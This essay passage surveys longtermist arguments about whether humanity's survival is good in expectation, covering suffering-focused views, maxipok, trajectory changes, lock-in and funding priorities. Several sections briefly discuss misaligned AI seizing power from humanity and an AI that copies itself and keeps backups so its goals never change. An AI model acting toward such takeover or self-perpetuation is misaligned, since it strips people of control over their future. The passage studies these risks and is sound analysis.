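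Indifference can still do enormous harm. People built factory farms to get cheap meat, not to make animals suffer. Future agents might likewise create huge numbers of sentient "tools", such as simulated minds for experiments, without caring about their welfare. Brauner and Grosse-Holz answer that agents who set out to create happiness could do it much more efficiently than others would create suffering by accident. If a unit of resources produces 1,000 units of welfare when used to design happy minds, and one unit of suffering when used for neglected tools, then the good from 1% of resources used by altruists outweighs the harm from the other 99% by about ten to one.

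That ratio depends on the guess about efficiency, and critics dispute it on two grounds. Breeding chickens for productivity has left many of them in chronic pain, so neglecting welfare may do more damage than random side effects would. Great value may also be harder to create than great suffering. The philosopher Thomas Hurka compares a world of intense but mindless pleasure, which seems good but not very good, with a world of intense physical pain, which seems terrible. If a very good life also needs knowledge, freedom and friendship, mass-producing pleasure would achieve little, while mass-producing pain would still be a disaster.

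In a toy model from Forethought's essay, a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected value is then (1/2)⁵, or about 3% of the maximum. If suffering subtracted more than that, the expected total would be negative. MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, also expects a surviving humanity to achieve only a small fraction of what it could, but he treats this as a reason to improve the future, not as a sign that it will be bad.

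Brauner has since said that he does not find the argument from future preferences very strong on its own. He gives more weight to the chance that humanity's descendants will relieve existing suffering, to the lasting effects of smaller catastrophes, and to the possibility that other civilizations would do worse.

### How much suffering should count

The arguments above rest on the assumption that happiness can make up for suffering. On a suffering-focused view, which gives preventing suffering much more weight than creating happiness, a mostly happy future could still be worse than none. A common argument for such views starts from what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called the Very Repugnant Conclusion. In one imaginary world, 10 billion people have wonderful lives, each worth 100 units of welfare. In a second, 100 billion people live in torment, each at −100, and everyone else has a life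 worth only 0.01. On the total view, the second world is better as soon as it contains more than 1.1 quadrillion of these barely good lives.

Giving suffering somewhat more weight does not avoid this conclusion, because a larger number of barely good lives makes up the difference. Avoiding it requires the stronger view that no amount of happiness, or at least of mild happiness, can make up for the worst suffering. Some people find that view natural because they would refuse a week of the worst possible torture whatever happiness they were offered afterwards. But people often accept tiny risks of terrible harm for small benefits, such as when they walk to a shop in a city where kidnappings occasionally happen. If nothing can make up for torture, it is hard to see how any ordinary pleasure could justify even the smallest chance of it. Tiny probabilities cause the same difficulty for expected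 value on the total view, so it doesn't clearly favour either side.

Each side can also attribute the other's intuitions to bias. People struggle to imagine happiness on the scale of trillions of lives, which may make them undervalue it. But evolution favours creatures that consider life worth living regardless of how good or bad it is.

Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* surveys a wider range of theories. They diverge, for example, on the value of a future that adds 100 people with welfare of 10 and 10 people with welfare of −50.

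| View | Value of adding these lives |
|---|---|
| Total view | +500 |
| Suffering counts for more than happiness | Negative if it counts for more than twice as much |
| Procreation asymmetry: bad lives count against a future, but good lives do not count for it | −500 |
| Critical-level view: a life adds value only above a threshold, here 6 | −160 |
| Average view | Positive only if the average would otherwise be below about 4.5 |

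Mogensen also discusses the philosopher David Benatar, who holds that coming into existence is always a harm. On that view, adding even the 100 happy people would be bad. Someone unsure which view is right can't simply follow the total view on the ground that the most is at stake if it is true. If suffering grows with the population, the stakes on suffering-focused views grow just as fast.

### A ceiling on value without a floor

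Another argument for a negative answer starts from the common-sense idea that a future can be so good that making it bigger hardly improves it. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, describes a utopia of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free. Few people would trade it for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. This suggests that value has an upper limit and that the utopia is close to it.

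A lower limit is much harder to believe in. Imagine a solar system full of beings in agony, and then ten times as many of them. The second case seems about ten times as bad, however bad the first already was. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach, so if the utopia is worth about 1, filling all of them with suffering would be worth −10²² or less. With probability q of that outcome, and the utopia otherwise, the expected value of survival is at most

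(1 − q) × 1 − q × 10²²

which is negative for any q above about 1 in 10²². Hardly anyone could be confident that the probability is lower than that. Forethought presents this as a problem for views with a ceiling and no floor, not as a case for extinction.

The threshold is close to the odds on the devil's last ticket in Beckstead and Thomas's story, so the argument lets an extremely small probability determine whether survival has positive expected value. An upper limit on value was attractive partly because it prevents tiny chances of enormous gains from having this effect, but tiny chances of enormous losses still can unless there is also a lower limit. A lower limit would reduce the problem. If the worst possible future were worth −100, survival would be bad only if the chance of that future were above about 1%. But a lower limit also implies that once a world is terrible enough, tormenting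 billions more beings makes almost no difference to its value.

### Leaving the decision to later generations

Someone unsure whether human survival has positive expected value might still want humanity to survive so that wiser descendants can decide whether to settle space. Extinction removes that choice, and economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this benefit is real but small, because the people most likely to do harm are the least likely to hold back for moral reasons. They illustrate this with four equally likely cases.

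| | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
|---|---|---|
| A suffering-focused view is right | −100 | −10 |
| A balanced view is right | −5 | 100 |

Without the option, the expected value is −3.75. Good agents who discovered that the suffering-focused view was right would stay on Earth, which changes −10 to 0 and raises the expected value to −1.25. Indifferent agents would settle space anyway, so the −100 remains. If they also stayed on Earth whenever settlement was bad, the expected value would be 25.

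In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's fuller model, the value of the future has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, and the option not to settle space is worth 0.07. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution centred on zero, an option that everyone used perfectly would be worth about 0.22, roughly three times as much. Even 0.07 may be too high, because a decision not to settle would have to hold against economic pressure and against any single group that wanted to leave. A civilization that had survived long enough to face the choice would also probably favour spreading life, whether or not doing so was good.

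### If humans do not settle space, others might

The discussion so far has assigned extinction a value of zero, which assumes that the universe would stay empty without humans. But another species might evolve on Earth and settle space, or aliens might reach the region humans would have settled. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that, by human standards, either outcome would be worse than human settlement, because human values probably depend partly on human biology and culture.

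They explain the effect with two imaginary people. Ana thinks human settlement would be bad, so she should think settlement by others would be even worse, which should make her less hostile to human survival. Chris thinks human settlement would be good. His estimate of the value of human survival could rise if he thinks the others would do harm, or fall if he thinks they would do good, but less of it.

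Suppose Ana expects human settlement to produce 40 units of value and 60 of disvalue, and Chris expects the reverse. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that if humans die out, there is a 30% chance of an alternative civilization. Suppose it would also produce 100 units of value and disvalue combined, with a ratio of value to disvalue r times the human one. Preventing extinction is then worth the net value of human settlement minus 30% of the net value of the alternative.

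| | If the universe would stay empty | r = 0.8 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −20 | −10.9 | −5 |
| Chris | +20 | +17.3 | +24.3 |

Ana's estimate moves towards zero in both cases but does not cross it. To favour human survival on this ground alone, she would have to think settlement by others more than 3.3 times as bad as settlement by humans, since 1 ÷ 0.3 is about 3.3. Any such figure is hard to defend because we have only one civilization to learn from. Humans have extended moral concern to strangers and some animals, but they have also committed genocide and built factory farms. Other settlers would start later and reach less of space, though on Ord's figures a delay of 100 million years puts only about 2% of the reachable galaxies out of reach.

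The universe may also already contain suffering that humanity's descendants could relieve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a 20% probability that people would eventually discover beings or things elsewhere in the universe that matter morally, and suppose that altruists would then spend a quarter of their resources on reducing the harm, which is about 5% in expectation. They also guess that agents will devote 40 times as much to altruistic goals as to opposite ones, so the resources spent on deliberate harm would equal about 2.5% of altruistic resources. On these figures, survival prevents twice as much disvalue as it creates, even for someone who gives no weight to happiness.

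They describe the inputs as wild guesses, and the conclusion depends on the ratio of 40 to 1. At 20 to 1 the harm prevented and the harm caused are about equal, and at 10 to 1 survival causes more than twice as much harm as it prevents. The calculation also assumes that the side effects of everything else future agents do are neutral. A well-meaning civilization could still create a great deal of suffering by spreading life wherever it went.

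### Which worlds an effort saves

Even if the future is good on average, preventing a particular catastrophe might not be. *Which World Gets Saved* (Trammell 2018) points out that an effort against extinction matters only in worlds where the catastrophe would otherwise have happened, and those worlds may not be typical. For example, an asteroid could hit any civilization, but a nuclear war is more likely to destroy a violent one, whose future might have been worse than average.

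Suppose there is an 80% chance that human nature allows lasting peace, which makes the future worth 100, and a 20% chance that it leads to endless wars and cruelty, which makes the future worth −200. The average is 40. An asteroid that is equally likely in both cases leaves this average unchanged, so deflecting it saves a future worth 40 in expectation. But if nuclear war would end humanity with a probability of 1% in the peaceful case and 10% in the violent one, about 71% of the worlds saved by preventing it are violent:

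0.2 × 0.10 ÷ (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 0.71

The expected value of the future saved is then about −114, although nothing about the future as a whole has changed. Trammell claims only that this can happen, and the negative result here depends on assuming a very bad violent future. If the violent future had a value of −20 instead, preventing the war would save a future worth about 14.

One reader replied that many nuclear risks come from accidents, which are little evidence of human nature. Trammell agreed that this might leave little difference between preventing nuclear war and deflecting asteroids. Another reader argued that violence depends heavily on circumstances, so one near-disaster is weak evidence about how people will behave for millions of years. Both replies shrink the effect, but we still need to ask what we can infer about a world from the fact that a catastrophe nearly happened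 there. Teaching people to care about a wider range of beings avoids much of the difficulty, because it lowers the risk of war only to the extent that it also makes the world better.

### Side effects of work against extinction

Efforts to reduce extinction risk always have other effects too. Pandemics and nuclear wars are much more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz fear that the survivors would rebuild with worse values and less cooperation. They estimate that preventing these lesser catastrophes adds about half as much long-term value as preventing extinction itself. Misaligned AI is an exception, because it is more likely to end humanity than to leave survivors to rebuild. Much of the work to reduce extinction risk also requires countries to cooperate, which makes war and arms races less likely.

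Optimists and pessimists both value these benefits, so they are a reason to reduce extinction risk even when it is unclear whether survival has positive expected value. They don't show that this work is the best use of money, since someone who mainly wants peace could promote it directly. The strongly suffering-focused writers whom Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote disagree about the work. Lukas Gloor finds most of it unpromising, except AI alignment, and Brian Tomasik no longer supports efforts against risks other than AI. David Pearce stresses that only humans or their successors could end the suffering of wild animals.

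None of this justifies trying to make extinction more likely. Anyone who tried would discredit the cause of reducing suffering and betray people with other values, whose cooperation that cause needs. A failed attempt could leave a damaged and crueller world, the outcome that people focused on reducing suffering have most reason to fear. The arguments that survival has negative expected value are also far too uncertain to override ordinary prohibitions on killing. Pessimists have better options, such as improving the treatment of animals and future digital minds.

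Many optimists also doubt that preventing extinction should come first. In March 2025, the EA Forum held an Existential Choices Debate Week, with a written symposium open to any user. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, Tremlett (2025) suggested asking whether any way of improving the future has moral support as broad as preventing extinction.

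## The maxipok rule and priorities in AI

In 2013 Bostrom argued that any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential could be about as bad as extinction, so altruists should try to prevent such losses too. He proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok: maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule is meant for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole. Bostrom does not treat it as absolute, because people have other moral ends and one existential catastrophe could even be good if it prevented a worse one. He defends the rule on practical grounds. Few people give money or effort out of impersonal concern, so the little they do give should go where it achieves the most.

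Despite its similar name, maxipok is very different from maximin, the principle of choosing the action with the best worst case. Nobody can remove existential risk entirely, so the worst case is always that everyone dies soon. Under maximin, we should therefore do whatever is best on that assumption, which Bostrom says would be to start partying. Lowering the risk from 10% to 9% doesn't change the worst case, so maximin gives no reason to do it, while maxipok does.

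### Four classes of catastrophe

Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into four classes, all defined in terms of technological maturity. He uses that term to mean economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible levels. AI could play a part in each class.

| Class | What happens | How AI could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Intelligent life from Earth dies out before technological maturity | AI helps someone make a weapon that kills everyone |
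| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A global regime uses AI surveillance to block further change |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity but can achieve only a small part of the possible value | Machines take over and use the world's resources badly |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them | Superintelligent advice makes this less likely |

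Bostrom's AI examples fall mainly under flawed realization. In one, machines replace people and build a rich and capable civilization, but the machines are not conscious, so no one is there to enjoy the wealth. In another, competition among machine intelligences destroys most of what was worth having. He pays little attention to subsequent ruination, because people today can influence what happens after maturity only by helping humanity reach it in good condition.

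Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originates on Earth, not the species *Homo sapiens*. If an AI killed every human and went on to settle the galaxy, intelligent life from Earth would not have died out. The event would still be an existential catastrophe if the AI's civilization achieved little of value, but it would be the same kind of catastrophe as the unconscious machines, not extinction by an asteroid strike.

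### From the rule to AI

Maxipok does not mention AI, but Bostrom expects new technologies to account for most existential risk, and he names machine intelligence among them, along with biotechnology and molecular nanotechnology. He reasons that humanity has survived natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so these are unlikely to end it in the next hundred, while it has no such record of surviving new technologies.

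AI also differs from the other two because developing it safely could reduce the remaining dangers. A technologically mature civilization would have superintelligent advisers to foresee threats, and it would have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover. The time of perils could end this way, which would make safe AI worth far more than reducing risk in a single century. This depends on whoever holds power taking the advice.

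In 2013, Bostrom wrote that estimates of 10% to 20% for total existential risk this century were fairly typical. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the total at 1 in 6 and attributed more than half of it to AI, with a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe from systems whose goals conflict with human ones. Both figures are personal judgments that predate today's AI.

More recent estimates separate extinction from other losses. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026) asked why people concerned with the far future had turned towards dangers such as extreme concentration of power. In the comments, MacAskill put the chance of an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars below 1%. He put the chance of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of Earth-originating civilization above 50%,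 though he would lower that figure somewhat if the effect also had to be predictable.

These two probabilities aren't enough to set priorities, because the events differ in how much would be lost. A 0.5% chance of losing everything is as bad in expectation as a 50% chance of losing 1%. Priorities also depend on how much anyone can change either probability, and in which direction.

### Why misaligned AI is a special case

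MacAskill's extinction figure is so low because he thinks AI would settle space in essentially all cases where it took power from humanity. He concludes that AI safety is about who guides the future, not whether there is one. A civilization run by misaligned AI might contain just as many minds as one run by humans, so the enormous populations in Bostrom's estimates do little to support work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

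If a future guided by humans is worth 1 and a future guided by misaligned AI is worth *a*, then cutting the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point gains 0.01 × (1 − *a*). If the AI civilization is worthless, the gain is the same as from cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point in an otherwise empty universe. If it is half as good as the human one, the gain is half as large, and if it is full of suffering, the gain is larger. Putting alignment first on these grounds therefore requires a view about what the AI would do with the stars, and knowing how many stars there are doesn't help in forming that view.

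Misaligned AI might not kill everyone. MacAskill puts the chance that the human species survives past 2100 after losing power at over 50%, and perhaps at 80% or more. By his estimate, present civilization needs about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, so a few AI systems with a slight wish to keep people around could easily spare that much. They might want to honor past promises or study humans. One commenter on Hutchinson's post thought there were compelling arguments that extinction was the most likely result, and another expected a takeover to kill either hardly anyone or nearly everyone. This disagreement matters enormously to people now alive, but it matters less under maxipok, because a nearly worthless future in which humanity is permanently powerless counts as a catastrophe whether or not anyone dies.

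### Beckstead's adjustment

In 2013, the philosopher Nick Beckstead asked why maxipok should count only drastic losses if the quality of the future matters as well as its existence. He accepted that shaping the far future matters more than speeding up progress, but pointed out that people can shape it in smaller ways too. He called a lasting shift in how the future unfolds a trajectory change. For example, the framers of the US Constitution could easily have written a different document, and the one they wrote still constrains governments because it is hard to amend. If some institutions or values of the present century last as long as civilization does, improving them slightly could be worth more than a small cut in existential risk. Bostrom's argument shows that both matter more than speed, but not which of the two matters more. Beckstead thought the possibility of such small improvements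 favored broad work such as improving education and political systems, since few people can predict which small changes will last.

Bostrom answered that weakening a principle can always make it more likely to be true, but that this eventually reduces it to "do what is best", which gives no guidance. He also noted that existential risk already includes permanent entry into a radically inferior state. He conceded that the concept is less useful if plausible futures vary continuously in value. But he suggested, in a part of the exchange that Forethought quotes, that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best path over time.

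### Existential impact and trajectory impact

MacAskill and Assadi build on this exchange in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*. They compare an action with a baseline in which people simply waste the time or money. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. With the value of catastrophe set at zero, the action's overall impact is:

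(P with action − P at baseline) × K at baseline + P with action × (K with action − K at baseline)

The first product is the action's existential impact, which comes from making catastrophe less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe happens.

Their example is a world in which small terrorist groups can make weapons capable of killing everyone. Forming a strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce cultural diversity, which would make the future 5% less valuable at all times. If the future at baseline is worth 1, the result is:

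(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

Forming the government saves 1% of the future's value but loses 5%, a net loss of 4%. Under maxipok, the government should be formed anyway. With the same 5% loss, it would be worth forming only if the risk it removed were above 5%.

A follower of maxipok could reply that no real government of this kind would cause a fixed 5% loss. Bostrom warned that a system able to monitor the whole world population could create existential risks of its own, including permanent rule by a repressive regime. If forming the government added more than one percentage point of such risk, maxipok would also rule it out. This reply answers many practical versions of the case, but the objection in principle remains, because maxipok does not count a permanent loss of 5%.

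### Are futures all or nothing?

Ignoring such losses would make sense if they hardly ever happened. MacAskill and Assadi call this premise Dichotomy: whatever people do, the future will almost certainly be either nearly worthless or close to some very high value. If that is true, the only way to do much good is to shift probability from the nearly worthless futures to the highly valuable ones.

One defense of Dichotomy develops Bostrom's suggestion that good civilizations converge. Perhaps any society that is decent enough will end up near the best one possible, much as a planet captures objects that pass close enough. Very rich people might also run out of selfish uses for their wealth and spend the rest on doing good. But a dictator who never dies might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Rich people's moral goals can also be mistaken,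 and MacAskill and Assadi imagine them covering the stars with temples to their god.

Another defense supposes that value has an upper limit low enough that most surviving civilizations come close to it. The limit would have to be within a narrow range. If it were too high, most futures would fall well short of it, and if it were too low, the world might already be near it and have little to gain from surviving. And if goodness has a limit but badness has no matching one, bad futures could still differ enormously in value, which again undermines Dichotomy.

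MacAskill and Assadi have the most trouble assessing the defense that the best use of resources may be over a thousand times better than nearly all the others people are likely to choose. If so, a civilization that missed it would achieve almost nothing by comparison. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next, which suggests that the best experiences could be far better than ordinary ones. But few people would give up ten years as good as the best moments of their lives for three days of the greatest possible bliss and ten years of feeling little. Three days is roughly a thousandth of ten years, so that preference implies the greatest bliss is less than a thousand times better than those moments. Human tastes are weak evidence about minds that engineers might design for happiness, and MacAskill and Assadi remain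 agnostic.

They have two objections that apply even if one of these defenses is partly right. The first is that several groups may divide space among themselves. Suppose that the best use of resources is a thousand times better than any other, and that the groups pursuing it control 30% of what humanity settles. The future is then worth about 30% of the maximum, which is far from both zero and the maximum. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90%, raising that share by one percentage point adds about 0.9% of the maximum, while cutting existential risk by one point adds only 0.3%. Nobody has good evidence on whether the two changes are equally easy to achieve.

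The objection is stronger if there are only a few groups. With thousands of independent groups, their differences would largely average out, making the total easier to predict and harder to change. Surviving until the division might then matter most.

The other objection appeals to uncertainty. Someone who gives some weight to Dichotomy and some to a smooth spread of outcomes should expect a mixture that includes many middling futures. Dichotomy could still dominate if much more is at stake when it is true. MacAskill and Assadi reply that if a view on which the best use is a thousand times better deserves extra weight because of its stakes, a view on which it is 100,000 times better deserves even more, unless it is at least a hundred times less likely. The weight keeps shifting to more extreme views, much as it does with the devil's tickets.

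These arguments make the strict form of Dichotomy hard to believe, but maxipok may not need it. MacAskill and Assadi test a demanding version of the rule, on which any action close to the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. Bostrom proposed maxipok as a rule of thumb, which can be useful if it usually gives better results than other simple rules. Maxipok could also rest on the weaker premise that most lasting mistakes would destroy at least nine-tenths of the future's value. Such mistakes would count as existential catastrophes, so following maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them. It is also far easier for rival governments to agree not to destroy the world than to agree on whose values should shape it.

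### Whether smaller changes can last

Trajectory changes are worth so much only if they last. MacAskill and Assadi think this century could see a lock-in, in which civilization enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, and they consider this at least as likely as extinction. Past rulers died and their successors changed course, but an AI system ordered to enforce a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check its goals against the original, so it need never die or change its goals. Space settlement could also lock in the distribution of power. Attackers would have to cross light-years to reach a star system whose owners could hide behind clouds of dust or threaten to destroy everything worth taking, so the first division of territory might be permanent. Even a short dictatorship could lead to lock-in, because a ruler with ten secure years might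 find a way to hold on for another twenty and gain the necessary AI in that time.

Hutchinson is less sure, because she thinks the effects of human actions usually fade within years or centuries, while extinction is clearly permanent. AI might let a dictator live forever, but new technology has repeatedly upset the balance of power, and AI will bring a great deal of new technology. When a commenter suggested that the values behind the first missions to other galaxies could become permanent, she replied that later, faster probes might overtake those missions.

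Ben Millwood, another commenter, argued that extinction is not so different. Preventing it this decade has lasting effects only if humanity does not die out soon afterwards, and most people who expect later risk to be very low think space settlement will reduce it. If settlement can protect the species, it may protect ideas and institutions too. One could still think that only survival will last, but that would need a separate argument.

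If only the end of Earth-originating civilization would have permanent effects, the right rule is to maximize that civilization's chance of survival, which is still not maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this narrower rule would not support work on AI alignment, because machines could carry the civilization on. Alignment therefore matters for the far future mainly if the goals of powerful AI systems persist, and people who accept that they do have less reason to doubt that other values and institutions could persist too.

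### What each side would fund

A funder who follows maxipok would concentrate on AI takeover and on engineered pandemics that could kill everyone. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* keeps these causes and adds what it calls grand challenges, events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Its added priorities include spreading control of advanced AI across countries and companies, settling the rights of digital minds before bad rules become permanent, and preventing a premature division of resources in space. It also suggests clauses that force governments to renew major treaties periodically.

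Many projects serve both lists. Hutchinson's examples are pausing AI development, which would allow time to prepare for all kinds of danger, and protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. The lists give different priorities when a funder has to choose between work on misaligned AI and work on stopping people from using obedient AI to seize power. She sees reasons to move some effort to the second problem: AI systems have come to understand human wishes better than many expected, progress has been fast but not sudden enough to rule out a planned power grab, and the US government respects the separation of powers less than it did. But she worries that part of the shift is due to fashion.

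MacAskill estimates that the effective altruism and AI safety communities still give AI safety 10 to 100 times as much quality-adjusted money and labor as they give to preventing AI-enabled concentration of power. If so, an extra dollar may do more good against concentration of power, even if that danger is smaller. He also asked 16 people at the Existential Security Summit in February 2026 where they would send a highly capable person. They ranked concentration of power first and misaligned AI second. The welfare and rights of AI systems came seventh and space governance ninth and last, so even this small and probably unrepresentative group did not endorse all of Forethought's list.

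### A case from people alive today

Most of this dispute disappears for someone who cares only about people who already exist. Extinction would still kill all of them, and Gregory Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimated what it would cost to make that less likely. The world then had 7.6 billion people with about 32.5 years left on average, or 247 billion life-years in all. Lewis assumed an extinction risk of 1% over the century, or 1 in 10,000 per year, and supposed that spending $1 billion would lower one year's risk by a hundredth of its level. The saving is:

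247 billion life-years × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 247,000 life-years

That comes to about $4,000 per life-year. When Lewis allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, the average rose to $9,200, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. This is far more than the roughly $100 that Thorstad gives for the best global health charities, but Lewis notes that it compares well with extra healthcare spending in rich countries.

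The result depends mainly on the size of the risk and the cost of reducing it, and Lewis's guess about that cost has little evidence behind it. If the risk over the century is 10% and is cut by the same proportion, the cost falls to about $400 per life-year. People who count only those now alive should care most about dangers in the next few decades, since most of those people will have died anyway by the end of the century. Lewis's figures also leave out the very long lives that some people hope AI will make possible, which are central to Bostrom's 2026 models and can favor haste as well as caution.

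Governments can make a similar calculation without adopting any theory about future generations. Suppose a country of 300 million people will spend up to $10 million to prevent one expected death. A 0.01-percentage-point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that kills all its citizens would save 30,000 lives in expectation, so it would be worth up to $300 billion. Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman defend this approach in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on catastrophic risks than governments now do. Arguments based on the astronomical value of the future go further and can imply that the present generation should make extreme sacrifices, which voters in a democracy have no obligation to accept.
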